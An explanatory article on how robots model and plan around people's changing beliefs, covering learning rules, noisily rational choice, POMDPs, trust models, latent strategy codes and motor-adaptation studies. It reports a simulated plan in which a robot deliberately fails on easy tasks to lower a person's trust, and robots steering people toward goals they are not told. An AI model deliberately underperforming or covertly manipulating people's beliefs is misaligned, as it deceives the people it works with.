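# How People Learn a Robot's Behavior: Dynamical Models and Robots That Plan With Them

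## A person's picture of a robot as a changing state

Anyone who works with a robot forms a picture of how it moves, what it is for and what it can do, and acts on that picture. Researchers in human-robot interaction have begun to represent this picture as numbers and to model mathematically how they change with experience. A robot with such a model can predict how its behavior will change what a person expects of it, and plan accordingly. The tools come mostly from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems that change over time.

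Suppose a person steers an unfamiliar robot arm with hand gestures, and a weak motor makes the arm always lag in one direction. At first the person points straight at a cup, and the arm stops short. After some tries, the person aims past the cup by about as much as the arm falls short, and reaches it. The arm hasn't changed, but the person now expects the lag. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) uses an arm of this kind, and most of the terms needed here come from how it sets up the problem.

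The person's *internal model* is the set of beliefs about the robot, the task or the world that currently guides their actions, written as numbers. For the arm, a single number may be enough to represent how far short the person expects it to fall. In other tasks, the numbers might represent a robot's inertia or the goal the person prefers. An *observation* is what the person sees or feels after acting, such as where the arm came to rest. The *learning rule* is the function that turns the current internal model and a new observation into the next internal model. The *action model* is the link from the internal model to what the person does. This link has to be assumed because a camera can record the person's gesture but not the expectation behind it.

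The remaining term is *state*, which means the quantities that, together with the next inputs, are enough to predict what happens next. The state of a thrown ball includes both its position and its velocity, because a rising ball and a falling one can pass through the same point. Similarly, two people may have the arm in the same place and want the same cup, yet gesture differently because only one of them expects the lag. To predict where the arm goes next, the state therefore has to include the person's internal model as well as the arm's position.

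These parts form a loop:

robot action → observation → changed internal model → changed human action → next robot action

Even a robot that offers no help takes part in it, because its physical response to each command is what the person learns from.

### Eleven corrections

A constructed illustration, with invented numbers, shows the loop at its simplest. The arm stops exactly 1 unit short of wherever the person points. Write θ for the person's estimate of this lag, and let it start at 0. On each try the person expects the arm to stop θ short and sees it stop 1 short, so expectation and observation differ by 1 − θ. The person corrects a fixed share k of that gap, the *learning rate*, here 0.2:

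new θ = θ + k × (1 − θ)

The first correction raises the estimate from 0 to 0.2, and the second raises it to 0.36. Each step leaves 80% of the previous error, so the error after n steps is 0.8 to the power n.

| Corrections made | Estimate of the lag | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.107 |
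| 11 | 0.91 | 0.086 |

The error falls below 0.1 at the eleventh correction. Most of the improvement comes early, with the first four corrections cutting the error by more than half, to 0.41. The number of corrections needed depends heavily on k. It is 4 for a person who corrects half the gap each time and 22 for one who corrects a tenth of it. This unassisted learner is the baseline that a teaching robot must improve on.

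The illustration is simplified, with a learner who sees the lag perfectly every time, never forgets, and keeps the same learning rate throughout. Still, working systems use similar arithmetic. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) built a controller for a car that repeatedly merges in front of the same driver. The controller uses the same kind of update to estimate how far the driver expects the car to yield. It takes a weighted average of its previous estimate and a new value computed from the gap between the cars and how fast that gap is closing.

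### Reacting and learning

A driver who brakes whenever a car cuts in is reacting to what that car does at that moment, and would brake the same way on the first morning as on the thirtieth. A driver who has met the car many times may learn to expect the cut and speed up beforehand to close the gap. An observer has to watch the same situation more than once to distinguish learning from reacting, because one changed response may be chance, but a steady drift over many repetitions points to a change in the person.

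Much work on robots that plan around people has used a fixed model of the person, a function that takes the present situation and the robot's action and returns the person's response. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes one such model, in which the person takes the robot's plan as given and chooses the response that best serves their own goals. Autonomous cars that treat people as moving obstacles can wait forever for a gap on the highway. A car that plans with this model will sometimes merge, because the model predicts that the driver behind can slow down. Dragan reports that, in a driving simulator, the car did significantly better by its own objective with this model than when it treated people as obstacles.

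A fixed model can capture a driver who brakes when the robot car cuts in, but not one who has learned to accelerate in anticipation, because it predicts the same response however often the car has cut in before. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), Sagheb, Mun and colleagues found that drivers yielded less and less over repeated encounters with a car that planned with a fixed model.

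*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) models a person whose next action may depend on everything that has happened so far. It compresses this history into the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively or aggressively, and the *response rule*, the pattern by which the person picks a strategy in reply to the robot. Some earlier models also let the strategy change, so a driver might turn defensive after being cut off and behave differently at the next encounter. The paper still classes these models as static because their response rule never changes, so the driver reacts to being cut off for the hundredth time just as they did the first time.

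A fixed function can still describe a learner if it takes the whole history as its input. A model of learning does need some record of the past, though, and the internal model is a compact way of keeping it. The BAIT controller keeps this record in two variables, one fast and one slow. The fast variable is the weight the driver currently gives to getting ahead and to avoiding a collision. The slow one, between 0 and 1, is how defensive the driver thinks the robot car is, and it drifts over many encounters. The slow variable affects the driving only through the fast one, with a driver who has come to see the car as defensive giving more weight to getting ahead.

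### From an internal model to an action

A learning rule by itself predicts nothing that a camera could record. The usual action model is *noisily rational* choice, also called Boltzmann rationality: people choose better actions more often than worse ones, with probability rising exponentially in the value of the action. If V(a; θ) is the value of action a to a person whose internal model is θ, then

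probability of a = exp(β V(a; θ)) ÷ the sum of exp(β V) over all available actions

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes β as the rationality parameter, which controls how consistently a person chooses the option with the higher reward. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to choose any option, and as β grows without limit the person always chooses the best one.

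The exponential form has a justification beyond convenience. Suppose a person settles for results that fall short of the best possible by some average amount. Many patterns of choice would produce that average. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that the noisily rational pattern is the one with maximum entropy, meaning that it spreads the choices as widely as the average allows and so assumes nothing else about the person.

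The arm example shows how the person's internal model affects their choice of action. Suppose the person can gesture straight at the cup or 1 unit past it, and the value of each gesture is minus the miss they expect. Let β be 3. With an estimate of 0, the person expects the straight gesture to land on the cup and picks it 95% of the time. After three corrections, the two gestures look about equally good, and the person picks the straight one 52% of the time. After eleven, they pick it 8% of the time. These percentages change only because θ changes, since the action model stays the same.

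The two functions therefore serve different purposes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) states that Boltzmann rationality is not itself a model of learning, and pairs it with a separate assumption that the learner's estimates approach the truth over time. When a person misses the cup, either function could explain the miss. The choice may have been noisy, or the person may have chosen well but wrongly believed that the arm does not lag. Repetition also helps tell these apart, since noise scatters the misses while a wrong estimate puts them all on the same side.

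Lopsided errors can have causes other than a wrong estimate. People who take an object from a robot may grab it in whatever way is comfortable at the moment, and then have to twist an arm to put it down. Dragan treats this as short-sightedness, which can occur even when someone's beliefs about the robot are accurate. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) offers an alternative to noisy rationality that allows for systematic errors, and warns that if noisy rationality cannot explain people's behavior when their goals are known, inverting it will not recover the right goals. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that the exponential form is not the only plausible kind of noise. In random-utility models, which are common in marketing research, people pick the best option after a random disturbance to each option's value. If the action model is wrong, a robot that tries to correct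 someone's beliefs may mistake a habit for a false belief.

### Planning when the internal model is hidden

To take this into account when choosing its actions, a robot needs a planning problem to solve. The standard one is the *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the future. A solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state to maximize the expected total reward.

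With the arm, the state would be the arm's position and the person's estimate of the lag. In each transition, the action model gives the person's likely gesture, the physics of the arm determines its new position, and the learning rule updates the person's estimate. The designer chooses the reward, which might depend on the number of misses or on the distance between the person's estimate and the true lag. Tian and colleagues set up their planning problem this way, with the person's internal model as part of the state.

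The robot must know the state to use such a policy, but no sensor can measure what a person expects. A *partially observable Markov decision process* handles hidden states. The robot keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and its policy assigns an action to every belief. After each action and observation, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, as *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (2021) describes. The person's internal model is then a *latent variable*, a quantity that nobody observes and that the robot must infer from behavior.

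Suppose the robot starts a round with even odds that the person's estimate is 0 or 1, and the person then points straight at the cup. Someone with estimate 0 does this 95% of the time and someone with estimate 1 only 5% of the time, so the robot now puts 95% probability on 0. The person has also watched the arm stop short, which may have changed their estimate. If it was 0, the learning rule moves it to 0.2. If it was 1, the person saw what they expected, and it stays at 1. The robot therefore starts the next round with 95% probability on 0.2 and 5% on 1. If it didn't apply the learning rule, its belief would always describe the person's estimate from one try earlier.

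Modeling a person's understanding as a hidden state also helps avoid mistaking good results for good understanding. Kamboj, Ranganathan and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-informed Data-driven Haptic Nudges for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning*, had people move a cursor by coordinating their finger joints inside a robotic glove that could buzz individual fingertips. They treat the learner's skill as hidden and the accuracy and straightness of each movement as noisy signs of it, because help aimed at immediate errors can encourage a bad compensating habit that reduces those errors without improving skill.

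Often only part of the state is hidden. A car's sensors can measure where both vehicles are but not how the other driver intends to respond, so Sagheb and colleagues model their driving problem as a mixed-observability process. Exact solutions quickly become impractical to compute, and a common shortcut is to plan as though the hidden part will be revealed at the next step. This saves a great deal of computation, but the robot then has no reason to act just to learn what the person is thinking.

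Even a robot that knew a person's internal model perfectly could not set it directly. Engineers call a system *underactuated* when its controls directly move only some of its parts. A crane operator, for example, drives the trolley, and the load swings on its cable in response. Dragan applies the term to interaction with people because a robot controls its own motors but affects a person's actions only through how the person responds. When a robot hands over a mug, it can hold the mug so that the grip a person finds comfortable is also a good one for putting the mug down, but the person still chooses the grip. *Influence*, a robot's choice of actions for the change they cause in a person's behavior or internal model, is therefore always indirect.

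The robot chooses a motion, the motion produces an observation, and the person's learning rule determines how that observation changes their internal model. With a learning rate of 0.2, the person in the illustration closes a fifth of the gap between what they expected and what they saw. The robot can change what the person sees by choosing a different motion, but it can't change the learning rate.

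## What the state has to contain

The person steering the arm had an internal model consisting of one number, the lag they expected. People also form beliefs about what a robot is trying to do, how capable it is and whether it will give way. These beliefs enter the action model at different points, so what the state has to contain depends on which of them matter for the task.

### Physics, goals and giving way

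A belief about a robot's physics changes what a person expects a command to do. Tian and colleagues assume that people predict motion with a linear formula:

next position = A × current position + B × command

The simulated arm's responsiveness, B, is 0.4 in every direction, so apart from the lag, the arm moves 0.4 units for each unit of command. A person who believes B is 0.5 and wants to move the arm 10 centimeters will send a command of 20, and the arm will move only 8 centimeters. The internal model for this arm has four numbers, one for responsiveness in each of three directions and one for the lag.

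A change of goal changes how much the person values the place where the predicted motion ends, but not the predicted motion itself. In another simulation by Tian and colleagues, a person wants to put an object into one of three trays and hasn't noticed that only one of them has room. The internal model concerns which tray to aim for, and the value of a position falls with its squared distance from that tray.

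Besides the person's goal, the robot's objective matters when the robot's next action affects how the person's choice turns out. In Sagheb and colleagues' driving problem, the robot car's reward weighs speed against safety, and the human driver doesn't know the weights. A driver who thinks the car puts speed first will expect it to cut in.

A belief about the car's readiness to give way is narrower, and can be as simple as a probability that the car will yield. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver who passes gains 10 points if the car yields and loses 100 if it doesn't, while waiting gains nothing. Passing is worthwhile only if the driver thinks the car is more than about 91% likely to yield. A driver whose estimate drifts from 85% to 95% over a month of commuting has reason to switch from waiting to passing, even though the road and the driver's goals haven't changed.

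Behavior alone may not show which belief has changed. In the study where drivers yielded less and less to a robot car, 45 people took part online and 10 in a driving simulator. They had all practiced without the robot car until they reached expert scores, so better driving probably doesn't explain the change. They may have learned that the car backs down, or they may only have learned to predict where it would be. Sagheb and colleagues describe the online participants as coming to ignore the car and the in-person drivers as anticipating and avoiding it.

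The action model also limits which beliefs a robot can track. Tian and colleagues assume that the person plans as though the robot adds no motion, which suits someone who doesn't know that the robot is guiding them. But this model can't represent beliefs about the robot's intentions, such as a driver's belief about whether a car will yield.

### Trust as a single number

A person's belief about a robot's competence affects how likely they think it is to succeed. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, using a robot arm that clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the arm reaches for an object, the person either lets it continue or picks up the object themselves. In one of their studies, inexperienced participants stopped the arm from taking the glass even though it could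 handle every object.

In principle, the decision to step in could depend on everything the person has seen the arm do. Chen and colleagues replace that history with trust, a single number θ between 1 and 7, which changes after each object:

next θ = c × θ + d + random noise

The coefficients c and d depend on the object and on whether the arm succeeded, the arm failed, or the person stepped in. When c is between 0 and 1, the update is equivalent to the learning rule from the arm illustration. The learning rate is 1 − c, and trust moves toward d ÷ (1 − c).

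For illustration, suppose c is 0.8 and d is 1.2 after a success, and c is 0.7 and d is 0.6 after a failure. Each success moves trust a fifth of the way toward 6, so two successes in a row raise it from 3 to 3.6 and then to 4.08. Each failure moves trust 30% of the way toward 2, which lowers trust by 1.2 points for someone at 6 but by only 0.3 for someone at 3.

Chen and colleagues estimated the real coefficients from 222 people online. Participants watched videos of the arm, chose whether to step in, and rated their trust after each object. Each rating was the average of four answers, to questions such as how far they could count on the robot to do its job. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and people with higher trust tended to lose more from a failure and gain less from a success. When people stepped in, their trust stayed about the same or fell slightly.

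Two more formulas lead from trust to action:

believed chance of success = S(g × θ + h)

chance of letting the arm continue = S(expected reward of letting it continue)

Here S(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into a probability, and g and h are coefficients for each object. Stepping in earns nothing, so the second formula describes a noisily rational choice between two options. The table lists the rewards in the experiment and what the formula implies for a person who thinks the arm is equally likely to succeed with any object.

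| Object | Reward if the arm succeeds | Reward if it fails | Lets it continue, believing success 60% likely | Lets it continue, believing success 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 65% | 71% |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 40% | 80% |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 14% | 86% |

People let the robot take the bottles even when they trust it little, but whether they let it take the glass depends mainly on their trust. A robot that plans with this model therefore takes the bottles first, so that its successes raise trust before it reaches for the glass.

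Chen and colleagues compared this robot with one that ignored trust and took the objects in order of reward, starting with the glass. The arm always succeeded in both conditions, and the robot that planned for trust estimated it without seeing the questionnaire. In the online experiment, with 201 people, participants stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass when the robot planned for trust. In the experiment with a real arm and 20 people, the reductions were 100% for the can and 71% for the glass. Teams with this robot also earned significantly more reward in both experiments. A robot that took the safest objects first without estimating trust might have done as well, but the experiments didn't include one.

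The behavioral data give the trust model only modest support. Its log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model predicts the recorded choices, was −153.4, slightly better than the −156.4 of a model in which people's beliefs about the arm never change. The trust model achieved this small advantage with an additional coefficient for each object.

More trust is not always better for the team. Chen and colleagues also computed a plan for an arm that drops the glass 90% of the time and can fail on purpose. The robot reaches for the can first to test the person's trust. If the person lets it continue, the robot infers that trust is high and deliberately fails with the bottles, so that the person will step in when it reaches for the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged a reward of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximized trust. They did not test it with participants.

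If a model represents trust as a single number, a person's beliefs about the robot all rise and fall together, so when the robot fails with the can, confidence in its handling of bottles drops too. Chen and colleagues suggest that several numbers, one for each of the robot's functions, might be more accurate. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) also uses one number, on the same scale, which changes depending on the kind of incident the robot meets, whether the person takes over, and whether the robot copes.

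### A strategy code without a stated meaning

The questionnaire defines trust, but a robot can also plan with numbers whose meaning nobody has defined. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, developed a method for repeated encounters, such as shots in air hockey. They assume the other player keeps one strategy throughout an encounter and then picks the next in response to what the robot did.

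The method trains two neural networks together. The encoder takes the robot's record of its states, actions and rewards in one encounter and outputs eight numbers that encode the strategy the other player will use next. The decoder takes this code and the robot's state and action at each moment of the next encounter, and predicts the state and reward that follow. Training adjusts both networks until the predictions fit what happened. Since nobody labels the strategies, the code captures whatever about the other player helps to predict the robot's own experience. The robot then learns by trial and error which actions, given the code, earn the most reward over many encounters.

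In the air hockey test, a robot arm blocked shots from another arm, which always aimed away from where the first arm had last blocked. The blocking arm stopped 18% of shots when it moved at random, 44% after ordinary trial-and-error learning, and 91% with the strategy code. When Xie and colleagues added a bonus for blocks on the left, the arm learned to block in places that made its opponent shoot left 41% of the time. A version that planned only one shot ahead faced an even spread of shots.

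There was much less evidence from play with people. The version that planned one shot ahead blocked 29 of 40 shots by one expert, who followed the same aiming rule, compared with 18 of 40 for ordinary trial-and-error learning. The version that influenced its opponent was too brittle for this test because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when people shot imprecisely.

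*RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) adapted the approach to partners who respond in different ways. Its encoder takes the last four encounters and outputs ten numbers, and its decoder predicts only the robot's rewards. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022) explains that prediction is difficult here because the robot cannot observe the partner's strategy or the rule for choosing it, and because that rule may change.

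In one study, a robot arm pushed four colored blocks different distances across a table, and a person stacked them into a tower. The robot earned more reward the closer the order of the blocks came to a target order, which participants were not told. Eighteen people built 35 towers each. Over the last five towers, the robot using the new method did significantly better than one using an earlier method, which assumes every partner responds in the same fixed way. The robot using the earlier method often left all the blocks at similar distances, and people stacked them at random. The one using the new method spaced the blocks out, which encouraged people to take the nearest one first.

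Parekh and colleagues had told the participants to build from the top down, from the middle out or from the ends in, though people did not follow these instructions exactly. The study therefore shows that a robot can use a person's building rule, but provides little evidence about how people would form one on their own.

Neither version of the code could serve as a target for teaching. When the robot in Tian and colleagues' work teaches, its reward falls with the squared distance between the person's estimate and the true value. This makes sense for a lag, because both quantities are lengths, but a strategy code has no true value for the person to approach. Multiplying every code by −1 and adjusting the decoder and the robot's policy to match would change every code without changing what the robot predicts or does.

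The code may also omit differences that a teacher needs to know about. If two people build the same towers for different reasons, the robot receives the same rewards from both, so the decoder doesn't have to distinguish them. Tian and colleagues write that teaching a correct internal model would not be possible with such implicit codes. The robot can still steer behavior toward an outcome, as it did when participants built the target tower without knowing that there was one. Researchers could interpret the codes afterwards by asking people what they believe and relating their answers to the codes, but this would require the labels that the method was designed to avoid.

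### Testing whether an estimate is a state

Trust and the strategy code each summarize a long history, and such a summary is a state only if it keeps everything that matters later. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) defines a sufficient information state as one that preserves the necessary information and the Markov property. The robot must be able to compute the summary's next value from its current value, the action and the new observation. According to *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026), the next summary and the expected cost must depend on the history only through the current summary. Planning with the summary is then equivalent to planning in a fully observed Markov decision process.

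One way to test a summary is to find two histories that lead to it and follow both with the same events. If the predictions then differ, the summary is missing something.

The arm that stops short provides an example. A newcomer has never used it, while a veteran made nine tries before the motor weakened and, on average, saw no lag. Both now estimate the lag at 0, but the veteran is more certain. Suppose that each person's belief is a bell curve centered on their estimate, with a variance of 1 for the newcomer and 0.1 for the veteran. Both then see the arm stop 1 unit short, and the variance of the observation, which measures how imprecise it is, is 1. For a person who follows Bayes' rule,

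learning rate = variance of the belief ÷ (variance of the belief + variance of the observation)

The newcomer corrects 1 ÷ 2 of the gap and moves to 0.5. The veteran corrects 0.1 ÷ 1.1 of it and moves to 0.09.

Before this observation, both point straight at the cup 95% of the time under the earlier action model, which depends only on the estimate. Afterwards, the newcomer does so 50% of the time and the veteran 92%. Their estimates were the same before the observation, so the estimate alone couldn't predict this difference and is not a state. The gap persists if both keep seeing a lag of 1.

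| Observations of the lag | Newcomer's estimate | Veteran's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

Adding the variance to the state solves the problem. In this example, the variance after each observation equals the learning rate just used, so it falls to 0.5 for the newcomer and 0.09 for the veteran. The current estimate and variance, together with the next observation, determine the next estimate and variance, so the veteran's nine earlier tries add no information. Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the learning rule. For people who always correct the same known share of the gap, the estimate alone would be enough.

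Trust may have failed this test among Chen and colleagues' participants. The same outcome changed their trust more when it came early in the task. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a primacy effect, a tendency to give early performance more weight. If they are right, a person whose trust is 4 after one success will respond differently to the next success than a person whose trust is 4 after several. However, the linear rule also predicts smaller gains as trust rises whenever c is below 1, so some of this pattern could appear without a primacy effect. Comparing people with equal trust but different histories would separate the two explanations.

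Strategy codes can fail the test too. In Xie and colleagues' formal problem, the next strategy depends on both the current strategy and the latest encounter, but their encoder receives only the encounter. They justify this by noting that the encounter often reveals the current strategy. When it doesn't, the robot can assign the same code to two players with different strategies. A single tower may also fit several building rules, which is why Parekh and colleagues use four encounters.

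A window of recent events is enough when everything is visible and the next state depends only on the current state and the k before it. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) covers such systems, in which those k + 1 states together form an information state. A window of four would not be enough for the veteran, because nine earlier tries still affect how much the veteran learns from the next one.

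### History in the learning rule but not in the plan

Tian and colleagues describe a learner in two ways that do not necessarily agree. In their general learning rule, the next estimate can depend on the initial estimate and the entire history of physical states and human actions. The state in their planning problem contains only the current physical state and the current estimate. The newcomer and the veteran could have started with the same initial estimate and still learn differently now. The general rule can represent this difference because it takes the veteran's nine tries as input, but the state in the planning problem is the same for both.

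The two descriptions agree if the next estimate depends only on the current one and the newest observation. Two of the simulated learners meet this condition. One adjusts its estimate by a fixed multiple of a gradient, which indicates how to change the estimate to make the latest motion seem more likely. The other does the same but ignores gradients below a threshold. The multiplier and the threshold are constant, so the planner doesn't need to track them.

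A third simulated learner, who uses Bayes' rule to decide among the three trays, needs a richer state. Suppose one person gives the trays probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and another gives them 90%, 5% and 5%. Both favor the first tray. Both then see a motion that is three times as likely if the second tray is the right one. The first person's probabilities become 25%, 56% and 19%, so they switch to the second tray. The second person's become 82%, 14% and 5%, so they stay with the first. A state that recorded only the favorite tray would fail the test. Tian and colleagues therefore use the probabilities as the internal model, storing two and obtaining the third by subtraction.

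The agreement is less certain for the model they fitted to real people. That model is a transformer, a neural network that processes sequences. It takes the steps so far as input and outputs the current estimates of responsiveness and lag. In principle, it could detect from the record of steps that someone's gestures have hardly changed and predict slow learning, but the estimates it passes to the planner don't include this information. A simulator that keeps the whole record can still produce realistic responses during training, but a policy that receives only the arm's position and the estimates has to treat the newcomer and the veteran alike.

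Any of several additions to the state would restore the agreement. The planner could keep the full history, which is always sufficient but grows with every step. It could keep a fixed window of recent history if older events no longer affect learning, or use the transformer's internal summary if that summary passes the test. For people who learn like the newcomer and the veteran, adding the variance of each estimated quantity would be enough. The omission probably matters less when everyone starts with similar experience, as in Tian and colleagues' user study, where each participant had a familiarization round before each condition.

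A larger state also gives the robot more to infer. Suppose it starts with even odds that the person is the newcomer or the veteran. A first gesture straight at the cup leaves the odds even, since both would make that gesture 95% of the time. If the person sees the arm stop short and then points straight again, the probability that this is the veteran rises to 65%. The robot needs more gestures to be confident, and the person keeps learning while it gathers them.

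## How an observation changes the internal model

The newcomer and the veteran learned different amounts from the same observation because one was more certain than the other. How far an observation moves an estimate can also depend on factors such as the size of the error, forgetting between tries, or a resemblance to something the person has met before. Each leads to a different learning rule. Tian and colleagues used a neural network to infer the rule from behavior, but a few simple rules show the options more clearly.

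### Four rules for the lagging arm

As before, the arm stops 1 unit short of wherever the person points, and the person's estimate θ starts at 0.

A gradient learner moves the estimate in the direction that makes the latest observation fit better, and moves it further where the fit improves more steeply:

new θ = θ + step size × slope of the fit at θ

If the fit is minus half the squared error, its slope is 1 − θ. A step size of 0.2 then gives the rule from the original illustration.

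The measure of fit matters most when an observation is far from what the person expected. The simulated gradient learner in Tian and colleagues' work follows the slope of a probability. If that probability is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the slope is proportional to error × exp(−error² ÷ 2), which is 0.61 for an error of 1 but only 0.03 for an error of 3. The learner therefore almost ignores the larger error. A learner that followed the slope of the logarithm of that probability would correct three times as much for an error of 3 as for an error of 1.

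A threshold learner ignores small errors. Suppose a person corrects a fifth of any error that is at least 0.3. Six corrections reduce the error to 0.262, and learning stops there, with the estimate at 0.738. The arm still falls short of what this person expects on every try, but never by enough to change the estimate, so a robot must keep intervening to teach them the rest.

A Bayesian learner, like the newcomer or the veteran, makes smaller updates as it becomes more certain. To compare this learner with the others, suppose the initial variance is 0.25 and the observation variance is 1, so that the first learning rate is 0.2. The next rates are 1/6, 1/7 and 1/8, and the error after n observations is 4 ÷ (4 + n). The error falls below 0.1 after 37 observations, compared with 11 for the gradient learner.

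This caution helps when observations are noisy and the lag is constant, because the learner averages over everything seen so far. A person who always corrects a fifth of the gap would keep reacting to the noise. But constant correction also has a Bayesian justification if the person expects the lag to change at random from try to try. If the standard deviation of that change is about 0.22 per try, each try adds as much uncertainty as an observation removes, and the learning rate stays at 0.2. In this sense, a learning rate reflects how much the person expects the arm to change.

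A forgetting learner loses part of the old estimate at each step. With a retention of 0.95 and a correction of 0.2,

new θ = 0.95 × θ + 0.2 × (1 − θ)

The estimate settles at 0.8. On each further try, the person forgets 5% of 0.8, which is 0.04, and regains 0.04 by correcting a fifth of the remaining error of 0.2, so more practice doesn't help.

| Observations | Gradient | Threshold | Bayesian | Forgetting |
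|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

After ten observations, the estimates of the threshold, Bayesian and forgetting learners are within 0.05 of each other, though only the Bayesian learner's estimate will ever reach the true value. An experiment could tell the learners apart by removing the errors and measuring what the person retains. The forgetting learner's estimate would fall by 5% per try, while the other estimates would stay the same.

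### Fast and slow learning

Researchers who study motor adaptation, the way people adjust their movements to a disturbance, have run this kind of test. A person holds the handle of a robot arm and reaches for a target while the robot pushes the hand sideways. At first the hand veers off course, but the person gradually learns to push back. To measure this learning, the robot occasionally confines the hand to a straight channel with stiff virtual walls. The hand can't veer, so the person has no error to learn from, and the hand's force against the wall shows what push the person expected.

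Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006), in *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, used such channels with 14 people. Each person made about 130 practice reaches against a push to one side, then 15 reaches against the opposite push, which were enough to cancel the visible effect of the practice. The participants then made 95 reaches in the channel.

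In the channel, people in the experiment began to push against the original force again. This *spontaneous recovery* grew over the first 10 to 20 channel reaches and then slowly faded. It occurred whichever direction people had practiced first. A forgetting learner whose estimate had returned to 0 would have stayed at 0 in the channel, because it would have had nothing left to forget and no errors to correct.

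Smith and colleagues explain it with two learning processes that share the same error. Let f be the force that the robot applies and x the force that the person expects, both as fractions of the full push. Then

error = f − x

next fast part = 0.59 × fast part + 0.21 × error

next slow part = 0.992 × slow part + 0.02 × error

x = fast part + slow part

On each reach, the fast part corrects 21% of the error but forgets 41% of what it has learned, while the slow part corrects only 2% but forgets less than 1%. These values best fit the average data. The 95% confidence interval for the fraction retained from one reach to the next is narrow for the slow part, at 0.990 to 0.994, and much wider for the fast part, at 0.43 to 0.76.

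Simulating the experiment with the equations shows where the recovery comes from. The simulation leaves out the channel reaches that Smith and colleagues mixed into the practice, and the values are rounded.

| Stage | Fast part | Slow part | Expected force |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 130 reaches against the first push | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| After 15 against the opposite push | −0.43 | 0.24 | −0.19 |
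| After 5 in the channel | −0.03 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| After 10 in the channel | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| After 90 in the channel | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The slow part remains after the opposite push, but a fast part of the opposite sign masks it. When the errors stop, the fast part disappears within a few reaches, and the slow part becomes visible again.

The force a person currently expects is therefore not enough to serve as the state, since someone who has never felt the push may also expect no force but will show no recovery. In simulations, the two processes also reproduce *savings*, the faster relearning of a disturbance a person has met before, because the slow process retains some of the earlier learning. The two processes also predict that a person will learn a push more slowly after long practice with the opposite one, because the slow process works against the new learning.

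Two processes may not be enough to explain learning over longer periods. In *Reduction in Learning Rates Associated with Anterograde Interference*, Sing and Smith (2010) had groups practice an opposite task after different amounts of earlier training. The groups' learning curves stayed further apart than the model predicts, perhaps because of still slower processes. *Timescales of motor memory formation in dual-adaptation* (2020) notes that most support for the model comes from experiments of at most a few hundred movements, while skills such as skiing take months or years. The model also responds only to error, regardless of how noisy the errors are. Foray, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Applied Motor Noise Affects Specific Learning Mechanisms during Short-Term Adaptation* by adding noise to the push.

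### Recognizing a situation

In the two-process model, a person has to relearn anything that has faded. But someone who has used both a healthy arm and a weak one might instead recognize the weak arm and recall how it behaves. Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021) model motor learning this way in *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires*. Their learner keeps a separate memory for each *context*, such as an object of a particular weight, and infers from the evidence which context applies.

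Before moving, the learner expects a weighted average:

expected force = sum over contexts of (probability of the context × estimate for that context)

After the movement, the learner uses what happened to revise the probabilities and then updates every memory. Leaving out a small constant drift,

next estimate for a context = retention × (estimate + revised probability × learning rate × error)

The error for each memory is the gap between what the person felt and what that memory predicted. An experience changes a memory very little if it probably belongs to another context. If no known context explains the experience well, the learner creates a new one.

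Suppose a person remembers a healthy arm with a lag of 0 and a weak arm with a lag of 1, and thinks there is a 10% chance that today's arm is the weak one, so they expect a lag of 0.1. If a short stop then raises that probability to 90%, they expect a lag of 0.9, even though neither memory has changed. Heald and colleagues call this *apparent learning*, as opposed to *proper learning*, which changes the memories themselves. A robot that tracks a single estimate would infer that the person has a learning rate of almost 0.9.

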